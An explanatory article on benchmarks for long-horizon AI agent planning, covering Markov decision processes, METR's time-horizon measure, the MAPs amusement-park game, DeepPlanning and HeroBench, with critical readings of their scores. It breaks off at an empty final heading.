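# Benchmarks for long-horizon agent planning: fixed goals, open-ended objectives and chance

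## Agents, environments and planning horizons

A language model is a program that reads text and writes text in reply. Developers now use such models for jobs that run to hundreds of steps, such as repairing software, watching a mailbox or managing a simulated business. To measure how well the models do, researchers build benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks with a fixed way of scoring. Benchmarks for long-horizon planning test whether a system can pursue a goal through many connected decisions. They differ in whether the task has a set end point or only a running total, and in whether chance affects the result of a move. These differences affect what one can conclude from a score.

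### The parts of a benchmark

In this field, an agent is a language model that repeatedly observes and acts. To test one, researchers need a model, a harness, an environment, an objective and a scoring rule. The harness is the software that surrounds the model, supplies its tools and standing instructions (the prompt), and keeps its history and notes. The environment is the program (occasionally the real setting) that receives the agent's actions and returns observations. The objective is what the agent is instructed to achieve, and the scoring rule converts the outcome into a number.

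All five are easy to pick out in a Microsoft test that Maldaner, Fourney and colleagues describe in *SentinelBench, a Benchmark for Long-Running Monitoring Agents*. The environment consists of ten imitation websites. In one of the hundred tasks, the objective is to watch a music site's trending feed and "like" a song when one appears whose lyrics mention the word "subway". Once the agent declares itself finished, a query against the site's database checks whether the right change is there, so the agent's own account of its success counts for nothing. The models included OpenAI's GPT-5.4, and each ran in two harnesses that differed only in the tool for waiting. (Usage varies: Maldaner and colleagues keep the word "harness" for the program that starts and grades the tasks, and other researchers call the software around the model a "scaffold".)

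In a simpler example, a language model plays the owner of a drinks stand, who orders stock each morning and sees the day's sales each evening. In the morning, the harness gives the model a prompt containing the instruction to make as much money as possible by the end of the summer, the cash in hand, the number of bottles in the cooler and the sales so far. The model writes out some reasoning and then orders a number of bottles. The harness checks the order's format and passes it to the environment, which subtracts the cost, adds the bottles, draws a random number of customers for the day and sells what it can. In the evening, the environment returns the sales figure, the harness adds it to the history, and the next turn begins.

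The history grows with every turn, and a model can read only a limited amount of text at once. Many harnesses therefore use compaction, which replaces a long history with a shorter summary so that the model can continue. The model loses whatever the summary leaves out, unless the harness has stored it elsewhere. SentinelBench has pairs of tasks that show why this loss matters. An agent can tell from a single screenshot whether a share price has passed $300, but to report that the price is up 10% it has to remember the starting price. GPT-4o and a small Qwen model did noticeably worse on the tasks that required memory, while GPT-5.4 did slightly better on them.

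A random-number generator produces the customers at the stand, and the seed is the number that fixes its draws. By reusing a seed, a researcher can give two agents the same sequence of busy and quiet days, or repeat a run. Results can still differ between runs because the model's own replies usually vary too.

### The formal description

The standard mathematical description of such a loop is the Markov decision process. Its state $s$ contains everything about the environment that bears on what can happen next: for the stand, the cash, the stock, the date, the weather, how well the neighbourhood likes the place. The agent chooses an action $a$, and the environment moves to a new state $s'$ with probability

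$$P(s' \mid s, a).$$

"Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on earlier states or actions. In a deterministic environment, a single next state $s'$ has probability 1, while in a stochastic one several next states are possible.

Each step also yields a reward $r(s,a,s')$, here the day's profit or loss. A policy $\pi$ is a rule for choosing actions, and following it produces a trajectory, the record of states and actions $\tau = (s_0, a_0, s_1, \dots, s_H)$. The return adds up the rewards along the way:

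$$R(\tau) = \sum_{t=0}^{H-1} r(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}).$$

The horizon $H$ is the number of decisions in the episode. Because outcomes may depend on chance, the agent's problem is to find the policy with the highest expected return, which is the average return over all trajectories the policy could produce. *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses the same notation for the deterministic case, with a function $T(s,a)$ in place of the probabilities.

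So far the agent sees the whole state. The owner of the stand does not. Customers who arrive after the last bottle has gone leave no mark in the sales figures, so a sold-out day reveals only that demand was at least as large as the stock. A partially observable Markov decision process covers this situation by adding an observation $o$, which the environment draws with a probability $O(o \mid s', a)$ that depends on the new state and the action just taken. An ideal agent would keep a belief $b$, a probability for every possible state, and revise it after each turn:

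$$b'(s') \propto O(o \mid s', a) \sum_{s} P(s' \mid s, a)\, b(s).$$

The sum predicts which state the environment is probably in after the action, and the factor in front corrects that prediction using what the agent then observed. Language-model agents rarely do this calculation and instead use their written history in place of the belief.

With full observation, an agent can decide well from the latest state alone and lose nothing by forgetting the rest. Under partial observation, the past contains evidence that the latest observation lacks, so compacting the history can seriously harm the agent's decisions. An action can also be worth taking purely for what it reveals. In SentinelBench, an agent asked to report when a colleague posts design mockups "in any channel" must keep opening channels to check, although opening them changes nothing the user cares about.

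### Planning, learning and acting

Within the loop, the agent plans, learns and acts. Planning is choosing actions by their predicted consequences, as when the owner orders extra stock ahead of a hot weekend. Learning is improving those predictions, for instance by working out from past sales how much heat affects demand. The agent's world model is its account, internal or written down, of how the environment responds. Acting is carrying out the choice and correcting course, for instance by placing the order in the right form, noticing that the delivery came up short and ordering again. An owner who is bad at any one of these can end up with an empty cooler on a hot Saturday, and no one can tell from the final takings which one was responsible.

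To isolate planning from other difficulties, Wang and colleagues used deterministic, fully observable environments and gave the agent access to the transitions and an evaluation signal while it planned. The agent answered questions by moving from fact to fact through a graph that always contained a path to the answer. They used one model, Llama 3.1 8B, and varied only the method of choosing steps. The greedy method takes the step with the best immediate score, beam search keeps several of the best-scoring partial paths, and lookahead simulates where each step would lead before choosing.

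The greedy method's accuracy fell steeply as the questions required more steps. Beam search helped only a little, and lookahead lost less accuracy. Most of the decline came from mistakes in the first step. When the experimenters forced a correct first step, the methods performed equally well, and when they forced a tempting but wrong one, all of them failed.

The paper also proves a worst-case result about any step-by-step score that ranks one action above another in some state. For every horizon of two or more decisions, and every number $M$ however large, there is a deterministic environment in which the greedy policy earns nothing and the best policy earns at least $M$. The proof shows that such traps can exist, but not how often real tasks contain them. The paper's title is also broader than its argument supports. "Reasoning" there means greedy choice by a local score, whereas a model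 that writes "if I buy this much today, the cash runs out by Friday" is looking ahead as it reasons. Llama 3.1 8B is a small model from 2024, so its accuracy is little guide to current agents. The experiment on the first move is more durable because it traces the failure to a particular decision.

### What "long-horizon" can mean

In the notation above, a long horizon means a large $H$, or many actions in one episode. Other researchers count tokens, the word fragments a model reads and writes, which measthe load on memory and budget. Builders of simulated businesses tend to count simulated days, but a simulated year can hold 365 decisions or twelve, depending on whether the agent places orders daily or monthly.

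These measures can grow at different rates within a single test. Events in SentinelBench happen on a schedule that the agent can't affect. Maldaner and colleagues stretched the tasks from a maximum of ten minutes to forty, keeping the user's request the same, and ran GPT-5.4 with each of two waiting tools. One tool makes the agent sleep for a set time and then look again. The other checks the page every second and calls the model only when something has changed. The median cost of a task rose from $1.17 to $4.65 with the first tool and from $0.23 to $0.48 with the second.

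A fourth measure is how long a skilled person would need for the same task, regardless of what the agent does. The evaluation nonprofit METR introduced it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), and it has become the best-known measure in the field.

### METR's time horizon

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% time horizon as the length of task, in human working time, at which an agent should succeed half the time. METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt most of the tasks and takes the geometric mean of their successful times. It then runs the agent six times on each task and fits a curve to the results. If $t$ is the human time, the curve has the form

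$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}},$$

where $h$ is the 50% horizon and $\beta$ sets how sharply success falls off as tasks get longer. Solving for $t$ gives the horizon at any success rate $p$, in the form that appears in METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026):

$$t_p = h\left(\frac{1}{p} - 1\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

At 80%, the bracket equals one quarter, so with $\beta = 1$ an agent with a 50% horizon of forty hours would have an 80% horizon of ten hours.

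The figure measures how difficult the tasks are, not how long an agent can run unattended. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. Succeeding half the time also does not mean that an agent has an even chance on every task. METR reports that GPT-5, which has a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on a third of the tasks of roughly that length, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

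*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, METR's latest update (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), appeared on November 20, 2026. Recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that length doubles roughly every 3.6 months, according to figures from The Information cited in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026). In March, the METR researcher Cotra (2026) had put Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval was wide because the model could do nearly all the tasks in the test, and by May METR was marking every reading above 16 hours as unreliable. The November update eases that problem by adding much longer tasks, but the human times for those tasks are mostly estimates.

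The doubling time of AI time horizons is much more certain than the horizons themselves. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reworked the analysis to allow for uncertainty in the human times, and the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation. However, a systematic error as large as the usual spread between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way, so an estimate of forty hours, or a working week, could mean anywhere from about 17 to 92 hours. Equal multiples also do not mean equal progress. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) refitted the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that difficulty for AI hardly changes between tasks of 2 and 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

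The kind of task matters at least as much as its length. METR's established suite consists mainly of self-contained technical work that a program can grade. The new suite includes some tasks that call for judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that in these tasks models had to design evaluations for METR's staff, who considered none of the evaluations useful.

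### Long episodes and late consequences

METR counts a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, rather than a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could each solve one without communicating. Its example of a truly long task is debugging a complex system, where each fix exposes new faults that make sense only to someone who knows what has already been tried.

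The same distinction applies to the stand. If unsold drinks spoil overnight, cash is plentiful, the owner knows the pattern of demand, and today's service doesn't affect tomorrow's demand, then a hundred-day summer is a hundred separate one-day problems. The expected return is a sum of daily terms and each order affects only its own term, so the greedy policy is optimal. An agent never needs to plan beyond the current day, though it can still do badly over the summer by growing careless or losing its records.

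If the supplier takes a week to deliver, the agent has to place every order with the weather and stock a week ahead in mind, whether the season lasts a fortnight or a year. Each day's decisions would also affect later days if bottles kept overnight, if the cash balance could run out, or if customers stopped coming after finding the cooler empty. How far ahead the agent must look for a single decision is therefore separate from $H$, and either can be large while the other is small. The greedy policy in Wang and colleagues' proof can lose everything in an episode of two decisions.

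Days can also depend on one another through what the agent knows. In the example of the drinks that spoil, the owner might start the summer without knowing the demand. Ordering more than seems sensible in the first week would waste some bottles, but it would show how many customers come and so improve every later order. Nothing physical carries over from one day to the next, yet an owner who treats each day as a separate problem may order too little all summer, selling out every day and never learning how many customers left without a drink.

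## Five properties that separate existing benchmarks

*Mini Amusement Parks (MAPs)* (Aroca-Ouellette, Berlot-Attwell and colleagues, 2025) compares existing benchmarks by five properties. Running the drinks stand has four of them: the owner makes a decision every day for a whole summer, serves a random number of customers, has to work out the pattern of demand along the way and can always earn a little more. It would have the fifth if the owner could also choose where on the beach to set up. The paper, which appeared in November 2025 and was revised in July 2026, introduces a game about running an amusement park and argues that no earlier benchmark with human results combines all five properties in a realistic setting.

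An open-ended objective is a quantity to maximize, so the task is never complete. Long-horizon planning requires the agent to sequence many decisions and foresee their later effects. Active learning of the environment requires it to run its own experiments to find out how things work. A task involves spatial reasoning when the result depends on where things are, and it has stochastic transitions when the result depends on chance.

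### The benchmarks and their ratings

The comparison covers nine earlier benchmarks. Three consist of ordinary computer work. In WebShop, an agent finds, customises and buys a product in a simulated online shop. WebArena has 812 tasks on several kinds of website, and OSWorld has 369 tasks on a computer, such as moving files and formatting spreadsheets. Two are game worlds in which each step unlocks the next. In Crafter, the player gathers resources on a grid, makes increasingly complex tools and fights monsters. In DiscoveryWorld, the player runs a series of scientific experiments that lead to a discovery.

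Three more are abstract puzzles. In ARC-AGI-2, the agent sees a few examples of coloured grids and must find the rule that transforms one into another. AutumnBench lets the agent interact with a small grid world and then tests whether it understands how that world behaves. IVRE is based on a child psychology experiment in which children work out which objects set off a machine. Vending-Bench has the agent run a simulated vending machine for hundreds of days.

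Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues rate them as follows.

| Benchmark | Open-ended objective | Long-horizon planning | Active learning | Spatial reasoning | Stochastic transitions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2 | no | no | partly | yes | no |
| AutumnBench | no | partly | yes | yes | yes |
| Crafter | no | yes | partly | yes | no |
| IVRE | no | no | partly | no | no |
| DiscoveryWorld | no | yes | partly | yes | no |
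| WebShop | no | yes | partly | yes | no |
| WebArena | no | yes | partly | yes | no |
| OSWorld | no | yes | partly | yes | no |
| Vending-Bench | yes | yes | partly | no | yes |
| MAPs | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |

The five properties separate these benchmarks only coarsely. Crafter, DiscoveryWorld, WebShop, WebArena and OSWorld all have the same ratings, although fighting monsters in Crafter and formatting a spreadsheet in OSWorld have little in common as planning problems. Vending-Bench is the only earlier benchmark rated "yes" for both open-ended objective and stochastic transitions. AutumnBench also involves chance, but its tasks have set goals.

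### How far the claim holds

This is the basis of the paper's main claim about earlier work. Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues write that, of the environments compared, "only Vending-Bench evaluates open-ended optimization under uncertainty". The others are deterministic or have goals that an agent either meets or misses.

The claim covers only benchmarks that report human performance. This excludes a simulated business with random customers and a profit to maximise if nobody has measured how well people run it. Skyfall, the company behind MAPs, has built one of these itself. *CASSANDRA* (Lymperopoulos, Rajasekharan and colleagues, 2026) describes a coffee-shop simulator in which an agent sets prices and manages stock for fifty days, and sales depend on customers' random behaviour. The paper compares several planning agents in the simulator with one another, but not with people.

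Even among benchmarks with human results, the MAPs paper names a counterexample, NetHack. Chance decides most fights in this dungeon game, and the research version rewards the player's running score. The paper's survey of earlier work lists it under open-ended benchmarks with a human baseline and calls it "an exception" among survival games, which mostly have tasks to complete. Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues set it aside because it doesn't resemble real work and has no procedure for testing whether an agent can learn from a few trials. Those are fair reasons to want another benchmark, but neither concerns open-ended optimisation under uncertainty. The claim therefore holds for the nine benchmarks in the table, but not for benchmarks with human results in general.

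The requirement of human data also carries less weight than one might expect. Vending-Bench satisfies it with the result of a single participant.

Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues rated their own benchmark, MAPs, and chose as the table's columns the five challenges they had designed it to pose, so it was certain to have all five. A column for real software would have favoured OSWorld.

Some of the individual ratings are open to question too. WebShop gets a "yes" for long-horizon planning, but buying a product that fits a description usually takes a fairly short run of searches and clicks, and a poor click early on rarely does lasting damage because the agent can go back. An amusement park that spends its money on the wrong ride in the first week may stay poor for the rest of the game. The paper gives no minimum number of steps, or of steps that depend on one another, that would put the two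 in the same category. Crafter's "no" for stochastic transitions looks wrong, since its cows and zombies move partly at random. (Its "no" for an open-ended objective is enough to keep it from being another counterexample.)

The "yes" for MAPs under active learning also needs a qualification. It is based on a practice mode, in which an agent can give itself money, undo a day or switch to another park to see how the game responds. In the standard test, the agent gets the full manual but no practice. Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues criticize Vending-Bench for testing agents without first giving them a chance to learn. By that standard, the test behind their own main scores should be rated "partly".

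Skyfall has a commercial interest in the subject. Two of its founders, Sam Pasupalak and Kaheer Suleman, co-wrote the paper. PYMNTS's *An AI Is About to Become a First-Time CEO* reports that the company came out of stealth on July 20, 2026, ten days after the paper was revised. According to Gizmodo's *This Startup Wants to Buy a Company*, Skyfall plans to buy a small software or online retail business for up to $1 million, let its AI run much of it and double the revenue in six months. The founders say that language models alone won't be enough for this and propose adding "enterprise world models". Language models do badly on the benchmark, and the paper attributes this partly to a poor grasp of how the environment works, which suits Skyfall's pitch very well. None of this makes the scores wrong, and because the game's code is public, other researchers can repeat the runs and try other models.

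### How the park works

The park in MAPs is a 20-by-20 grid with an entrance, an exit, a path between them and some water. Every morning the player takes one action, such as building a ride, hiring a mechanic or changing a price, so a player who hires a janitor can't build anything that day. Guests then spend the day in the park, and the player sees the results. An easy game lasts 50 days and a medium game 100, so the horizon $H$ is 50 or 100 decisions.

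Rides (carousels, Ferris wheels and roller coasters) attract guests, and a park without any gets none. Shops sell food, drink and extras such as souvenirs, and throw away unsold stock each evening. Janitors clean, mechanics repair broken rides, and other staff do jobs such as entertaining people in queues. Everything comes in four grades, from yellow (cheap) through blue and green to red. A yellow carousel costs $250 and a red roller coaster $100,000. In an easy game all grades are available from the start, while in a medium game the player starts with yellow and has to pay for research to unlock the others.

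The randomness comes from the guests. They arrive with varying levels of money, energy, hunger, thirst and happiness. A hungry guest looks for food, but the game picks the shop at random. The number of guests depends on the capacity of the rides and on the park's rating, which falls when the park is dirty, rides are out of service or too few guests leave happy.

These rules can produce effects that outlast the action that caused them. GPT-5, OpenAI's main model of August 2025, sometimes built so many rides that its cheap janitors couldn't keep up. A busy day left the park filthy, so few people came the next day. The janitors then caught up, and the crowds came back. Researching better janitors would have fixed the problem, but GPT-5 usually went on building roller coasters.

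The final score is the value of the park on the last day:

$$V = \text{cash} + 0.66 \times \text{building costs} + \text{credit for research}.$$

The second term is what the player would get by selling every ride and shop. The paper prints the full state of a medium game after five actions, so readers can check the formula. The player has built a carousel for $250, a drink shop for $100 and a food shop for $200, and has hired a janitor and a clown. The player has $387 in cash and has done no research, so the value is $387 + 0.66 × $550 = $750, which is the figure the game displays.

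The formula makes the timing of an investment matter. A red roller coaster loses $34,000 of its price as soon as it is built, and has to earn that back after running costs before the game ends. It may be an excellent purchase on day 20 but is almost certainly a bad one on day 98. Research also loses money at first. At the slow speed it costs $2,000 a day and adds $1,500 to the park's value, a loss of $500 a day. At the fast speed it costs $32,000 and adds $6,000. An agent that maximised each day's value would therefore never do any research, which pays only if the player can afford what it unlocks and has enough days left to profit from it.

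### Scores as a share of the human figure

In the main test, the agent's prompt contained the manual, the objective, and the states and actions from the five most recent days. The harness prompted the model to write down its reasoning before each action. Each model played nine games at each difficulty, three on each of three boards. Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues divided each final value by a human figure for the same board and averaged the results, so 100% would mean that the model matched the human figures on average.

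The human figures come from a public online leaderboard, where players could retry a board as often as they liked and share strategies. They are meant as a ceiling, not a typical person's first attempt, so low percentages are less bad than they look.

In the revised paper, GPT-5 reaches 8.80% of that ceiling on easy and 4.44% on medium. The scores in the first version were higher, more because of the ceiling than the models, but they show how GPT-5 compared with other models of the time.

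| Model | Easy, first version | Medium, first version |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 13.89% | 7.16% |
| Grok 4 | 6.62% | 0.62% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.53% | 1.43% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3.96% | 0.64% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 0.36% | 0.64% |

GPT-5 was clearly the best of the five, but the order of the next three on easy means very little. xAI's Grok 4 averaged about $123,000 in its three games on one board, with a standard deviation of $190,000, so one game must have ended at around $342,000 and the other two made about $27,000 between them. That one game, whether lucky or well played, accounts for roughly 5 of Grok 4's 6.62 percentage points. Nine games are enough to show that all these models were far below the best people, but not to rank models whose scores differ by a point or two.

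Results also vary widely between boards, which the averages don't show. On medium, GPT-5 reached 17% of the human figure on one board and less than 2% on another. Islands break up the park on the second board, and GPT-5 kept building rides there that no path led to. The human figure was also about four times as high there as on the first board.

The transcripts give some idea of what went wrong. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro waited on more than 40% of their turns, usually to save up for the next purchase, whereas the best human players almost never waited and instead adjusted stock or hired someone cheap while they saved. GPT-5 waited on fewer than 3% of its turns, but it built more than nine roller coasters for every carousel, although the manual advises variety. The models also didn't take into account that stock is free for yellow drink shops, so it makes sense to order far more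 than the shops could ever sell.

Mistakes like these are hard to attribute to one of the five properties, so Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues reran some of the games with one thing changed. Scores rose when a simple rule chose where to build, and when a small model could try out actions in a perfect copy of the game. Practice beforehand helped GPT-5 in the standard set-up but mostly did not help the other models.

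### Why the gap grew between versions

In the abstract of their first version, Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues report that people outperform models by a factor of 6.5 on easy and 9.8 on medium. The abstract of the July 2026 revision gives factors of 11.4 and 15.3. This increase does not by itself show that the models got worse.

Each factor is 100% divided by a model's score, so one can work out which score it came from. The factors of 6.5 and 9.8 come from GPT-5's scores after 100 days of practice, 15.47% and 10.21%. Its scores without practice, the ones in the table, would have given 7.2 and 14.0. In the revision, the factor of 11.4 comes from GPT-5's 8.80% on easy without practice, but the factor of 15.3 comes from its 6.52% on medium with practice. Its score on medium without practice, 4.44%, would have given 22.5.

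The revised abstract mixes two conditions, but the factors rose because GPT-5's scores fell in every comparable condition: from 13.89% to 8.80%, from 7.16% to 4.44%, and with practice on medium from 10.21% to 6.52%. Each fell by 36% to 38%, most likely because people got better at the game. A human figure about 1.6 times as high would produce all three drops without any change in how GPT-5 played, and that figure comes from a public leaderboard with unlimited retries, where scores tend to keep rising. The wording also suggests this, since the first abstract compares the models with "humans" and the revised one with "expert humans".

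The early human figures look unfinished. On one board, the figure was $1.04 million for a 100-day game and $1.26 million for a 50-day game, although people did much better in the longer game on average. Research slows the start of the 100-day game, which could explain the lower figure, but it seems more likely that few people had yet played that board well. Anyone who quotes a MAPs percentage should therefore say which version of the paper it comes from.

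### Newer runs

All five models in the main test date from 2025, and the time horizons that METR measures have since grown many times over. GPT-5's 4.44% is therefore a poor guide to what current models can do, though we can't infer from the growth in time horizons how much better they would be at running a park.

There seem to be no published MAPs results for models released in 2026, though the public leaderboard may hold some. The only later paper with MAPs runs appears to be *CASSANDRA*, also from Skyfall, which used GPT-4.1-mini, a small model older than GPT-5, because it was testing a planning method and not the latest models. The language model writes a program for the predictable parts of the game, such as what a purchase costs, and helps to design a statistical model for the unpredictable parts, such as how many guests will come. A search procedure then tries possible actions in this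 simulated park before choosing one. Lymperopoulos and colleagues report that the system predicts and plans better than the alternatives they tried, but it takes about an hour per action, while GPT-5 played an entire 100-day game in about two hours.

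## Goals to satisfy and quantities to maximise

MAPs has an open-ended objective, so its players can always do a little better. The song-liking task in SentinelBench is a satisfaction task, because an agent can't do any better once it has liked the right song.

A satisfaction task comes with a yes-or-no test. In the notation for trajectories, the test is a function $g(\tau)$ that equals 1 if the stated conditions hold and 0 if they don't. Often only the final state matters, as when a database query checks which song the agent liked. Other conditions concern the whole trajectory, such as a rule that the bank balance must never fall below zero. With an open-ended objective, the score is the return $R(\tau)$, and no value of it counts as done. The best policies are

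$$\pi_{\text{sat}} = \arg\max_\pi \Pr\big(g(\tau)=1\big), \qquad \pi_{\text{open}} = \arg\max_\pi \mathbb{E}\big[R(\tau)\big].$$

A satisfaction task is technically a special case of maximisation in which the return is 1 for success and 0 for failure, so the expected return is the probability of success. The practical difference is that all successful runs score the same.

### Two trips to Nanjing

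*DeepPlanning* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) includes a sample plan for three people taking a two-day trip from Hefei to Nanjing. Trains and taxis cost 613 yuan, two hotel rooms 882, meals 1,338 and tickets 90, for a total of 2,923 yuan. If the travellers had a budget of 6,000 yuan, a second plan could keep the same schedule but use a hotel at 1,400 yuan a room instead of 441 and a birthday dinner at 629 yuan a head instead of 294. It would cost 5,846 yuan, twice as much, and still meet every constraint.

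| | Cheaper plan | Dearer plan |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | 2,923 yuan | 5,846 yuan |
| Pass or fail | 1 | 1 |
| Lowest possible cost ÷ actual cost | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Budget left over | 3,077 yuan | 154 yuan |

The third row assumes that no valid plan costs less than 2,923 yuan. If the travellers want to spend as little as possible, the cheaper plan should score higher, but the size of the gap depends on the formula. The ratio between the two scores is 2 to 1 in the third row and 20 to 1 in the fourth. If the travellers would be happy to pay more for a better hotel, neither formula measures what they want, and it is fairer to give both plans the same pass.

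### Satisficing, and another meaning of "open-ended"

Classical planning, the branch of AI that searches for sequences of actions in fully described, deterministic worlds, has long had names for these two problems. A satisficing planner returns any plan that reaches the goal, while an optimal planner must return the best plan by a given measure, such as the number of moves. Optimal planning is usually much harder. In Blocksworld, where a robot arm restacks blocks one at a time, a planner can reach the goal by putting every block on the table and then building the required towers, which takes at most two moves per block. Finding the shortest sequence is NP-hard, so no known method does it quickly in every case. *On The Planning Abilities of OpenAI's o1 Models* (2024) counts valid and optimal plans separately in Blocksworld and one other domain, and reports that OpenAI's early reasoning models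 produced optimal plans more often than GPT-4.

The word "satisficing" comes from the economist Herbert Simon, who used it in the 1950s for how people choose when they lack the time or information to compare every option. They search until they find something good enough, like a house seller who accepts the first offer above a price set in advance. Simon's term describes how someone decides, whereas a satisfaction task is a way of scoring, and an agent's way of deciding may not match the way it is scored. An agent told to make as much money as possible may settle for a modest profit and wait out the year, while one that only has to stay within a budget may keep looking for the cheapest trip.

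"Open-ended" has a second meaning in research on artificial evolution, where it describes a system that keeps producing new and different things, as biological evolution does. Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues use "open-ended optimization" to mean maximising a quantity, which does not require novelty. A vending machine's bank balance is open-ended in their sense even if the agent sells the same two drinks all year. A program that keeps inventing new games is open-ended in the evolutionary sense, though it may not be maximising anything.

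### DeepPlanning

Most planning benchmarks for language models consist of satisfaction tasks. PlanBench (2023) tested models on classical problems such as Blocksworld. According to *SokoBench* (2026), results on these problems had become "encouraging though highly cost intensive" by January 2026, but models without outside tools remained weak. TravelPlanner (2024) has models plan multi-day trips within a budget, using search tools. Researchers still use it, although Zhang and colleagues object that it schedules trips by the day and not by the minute.

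DeepPlanning, from Alibaba's Qwen team, has 120 travel tasks, each in Chinese and English, and 120 shopping tasks in English. In the travel tasks, the agent uses nine tools to search a database of about 7,700 records, then writes a minute-by-minute schedule with costs for a trip of two to seven days. In the shopping tasks, it uses 15 tools to fill a cart while accounting for clothing sizes, delivery times, a budget and coupons. With coupons, a cart that seems more expensive can be the cheapest.

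Zhang and colleagues started each task with a basic trip or a set of products and added personal wishes, such as a flight after 7 a.m. Then they added obstacles that an agent can discover only through its tools, such as a museum that closes on the planned day or a flight with two seats left for four people. Finally, they adjusted the database until exactly one optimal solution remained.

For trips, 21 automatic checks cover eight aspects of common sense, including opening hours, travel times and the addition of costs. If $k$ of the eight aspects are free of errors, and $p$ is 1 when the plan meets every personal wish and 0 otherwise, the composite score is

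$$C = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\tfrac{k}{8} + p\right).$$

The strict score, case accuracy, counts a trip only if it meets all eight aspects ($k = 8$) and every personal wish ($p = 1$), and a cart only if its products exactly match the answer key. *HyperMCTS* (Xiao, Moudhgalya and colleagues, 2026) describes a trip that scored 93.8% on the composite but failed on case accuracy because it included the same attraction twice. The trip met seven of the eight aspects and all the personal wishes, so its composite score was $\tfrac{1}{2}(0.875 + 1)$.

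In January 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 at high reasoning effort had the best average case accuracy, 44.6%, and made about 224 tool calls per trip. By March, Claude Opus 4.6 led the leaderboard on Qwen's *DeepPlanning* page with 58.9%.

Two later papers changed the harness but not the model. Xiao and colleagues had Qwen3.6-27B, a fairly small model, try several plans for each task. Their search method records how well combinations of choices, such as a certain flight with a certain hotel, turned out in earlier attempts. In *HGM-Dual*, Paul, Quan and colleagues (2026) started with a simple harness for GPT-5.4-mini and had the larger GPT-5.4 rewrite it repeatedly, using the most frequent errors and a history of earlier edits.

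| Date | Model and conditions | Travel, composite | Travel, case accuracy | Shopping, case accuracy | Average case accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jan 2026 | GPT-5.2, high effort | 85.8 | 35.0 | 54.2 | 44.6 |
| Mar 2026 | GPT-5.2, high effort, revised shopping tasks | 85.8 | 35.0 | 61.4 | 48.2 |
| Mar 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6, maximum effort, revised shopping tasks | 83.2 | 61.5 | 56.2 | 58.9 |
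| Sep 2026 | Qwen3.6-27B, basic loop | 74.2 | 10.4 | 46.7 | 28.6 |
| Sep 2026 | Qwen3.6-27B, with search | 85.3 | 33.8 | 60.8 | 47.3 |
| Oct 2026 | GPT-5.4-mini, simple harness | 76.5 | 25.0 | 50.8 | 37.9 |
| Oct 2026 | GPT-5.4-mini, rewritten harness | 87.8 | 64.4 | 66.7 | 65.5 |

With its rewritten harness, GPT-5.4-mini scored higher on DeepPlanning than Claude Opus 4.6 had in March. The comparison somewhat favours GPT-5.4-mini, because half of the 120 tasks in each domain were also used to improve the harness. However, the harness also helped on the 60 trips that had not been used to improve it, where the share planned without any error rose from 26.7% to 65.4%. A DeepPlanning score therefore depends on both the model and its harness.

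Zhang and colleagues also examined 140 failed attempts by Claude Opus 4.5. The most common faults were failures to fit the parts of a plan together, such as overlapping activities or a missed combination of coupons. They counted 101 of these faults in 80 failed travel plans and 52 in 60 failed shopping carts. Unstated conditions, such as the number of seats left on a flight, caused more trouble than misread instructions.

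### HeroBench

Unlike DeepPlanning, *HeroBench* (Anokhin, Khalikov and colleagues, 2025) does not let agents look things up as they go. The model reads a complete description of a game world and writes its whole plan as one Python program, which it cannot correct once the program runs. The world is deterministic and has 70 locations, 25 kinds of monster and 208 items. The goal is to make a certain item or defeat a certain monster. Before a fight, the character usually needs better equipment, made from materials that may have to come from mines, workshops or other monsters.

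The model also has to work out which equipment is good enough. If a weapon has attack $a$, the character's other equipment strengthens it by $b$ per cent and the monster resists $r$ per cent, then each turn costs the monster

$$d = a\left(1 + \frac{b}{100}\right) - a\,\frac{r}{100}$$

points of health. With an attack of 40, a bonus of 10 and a resistance of 30, the damage is 32, so a monster with 160 points falls in five turns. The character wins if that happens before its own health runs out, and a win with one point left counts as much as a win with a hundred.

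Besides success rates, Anokhin and colleagues report a progress score, which gives credit for useful steps such as gathering the right materials. They tested about two dozen models on 180 tasks at nine levels of difficulty. xAI's Grok 4 succeeded on 91.7% and GPT-5 on 83.9%, with progress scores of 95.3 and 95.0. In a harder version, the character has to build up its crafting skills first, and the description includes tempting items that no one can make. Grok 4 still succeeded on 65% of those tasks, compared with 20% for GPT-5 and 5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The strongest models rarely got the details of the plan wrong, and most of their failures involved choosing the wrong equipment.

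HeroBench requires far fewer decisions than actions. On average, the ninth level takes 663 actions but has only 39 distinct subtasks, because one line of code can make the character mine the same ore sixty times. Grok 4 solved more than nine-tenths of the standard tasks in 2025, so only the harder version is likely to separate current models. No later scores seem to have been published.

### Cases near the border

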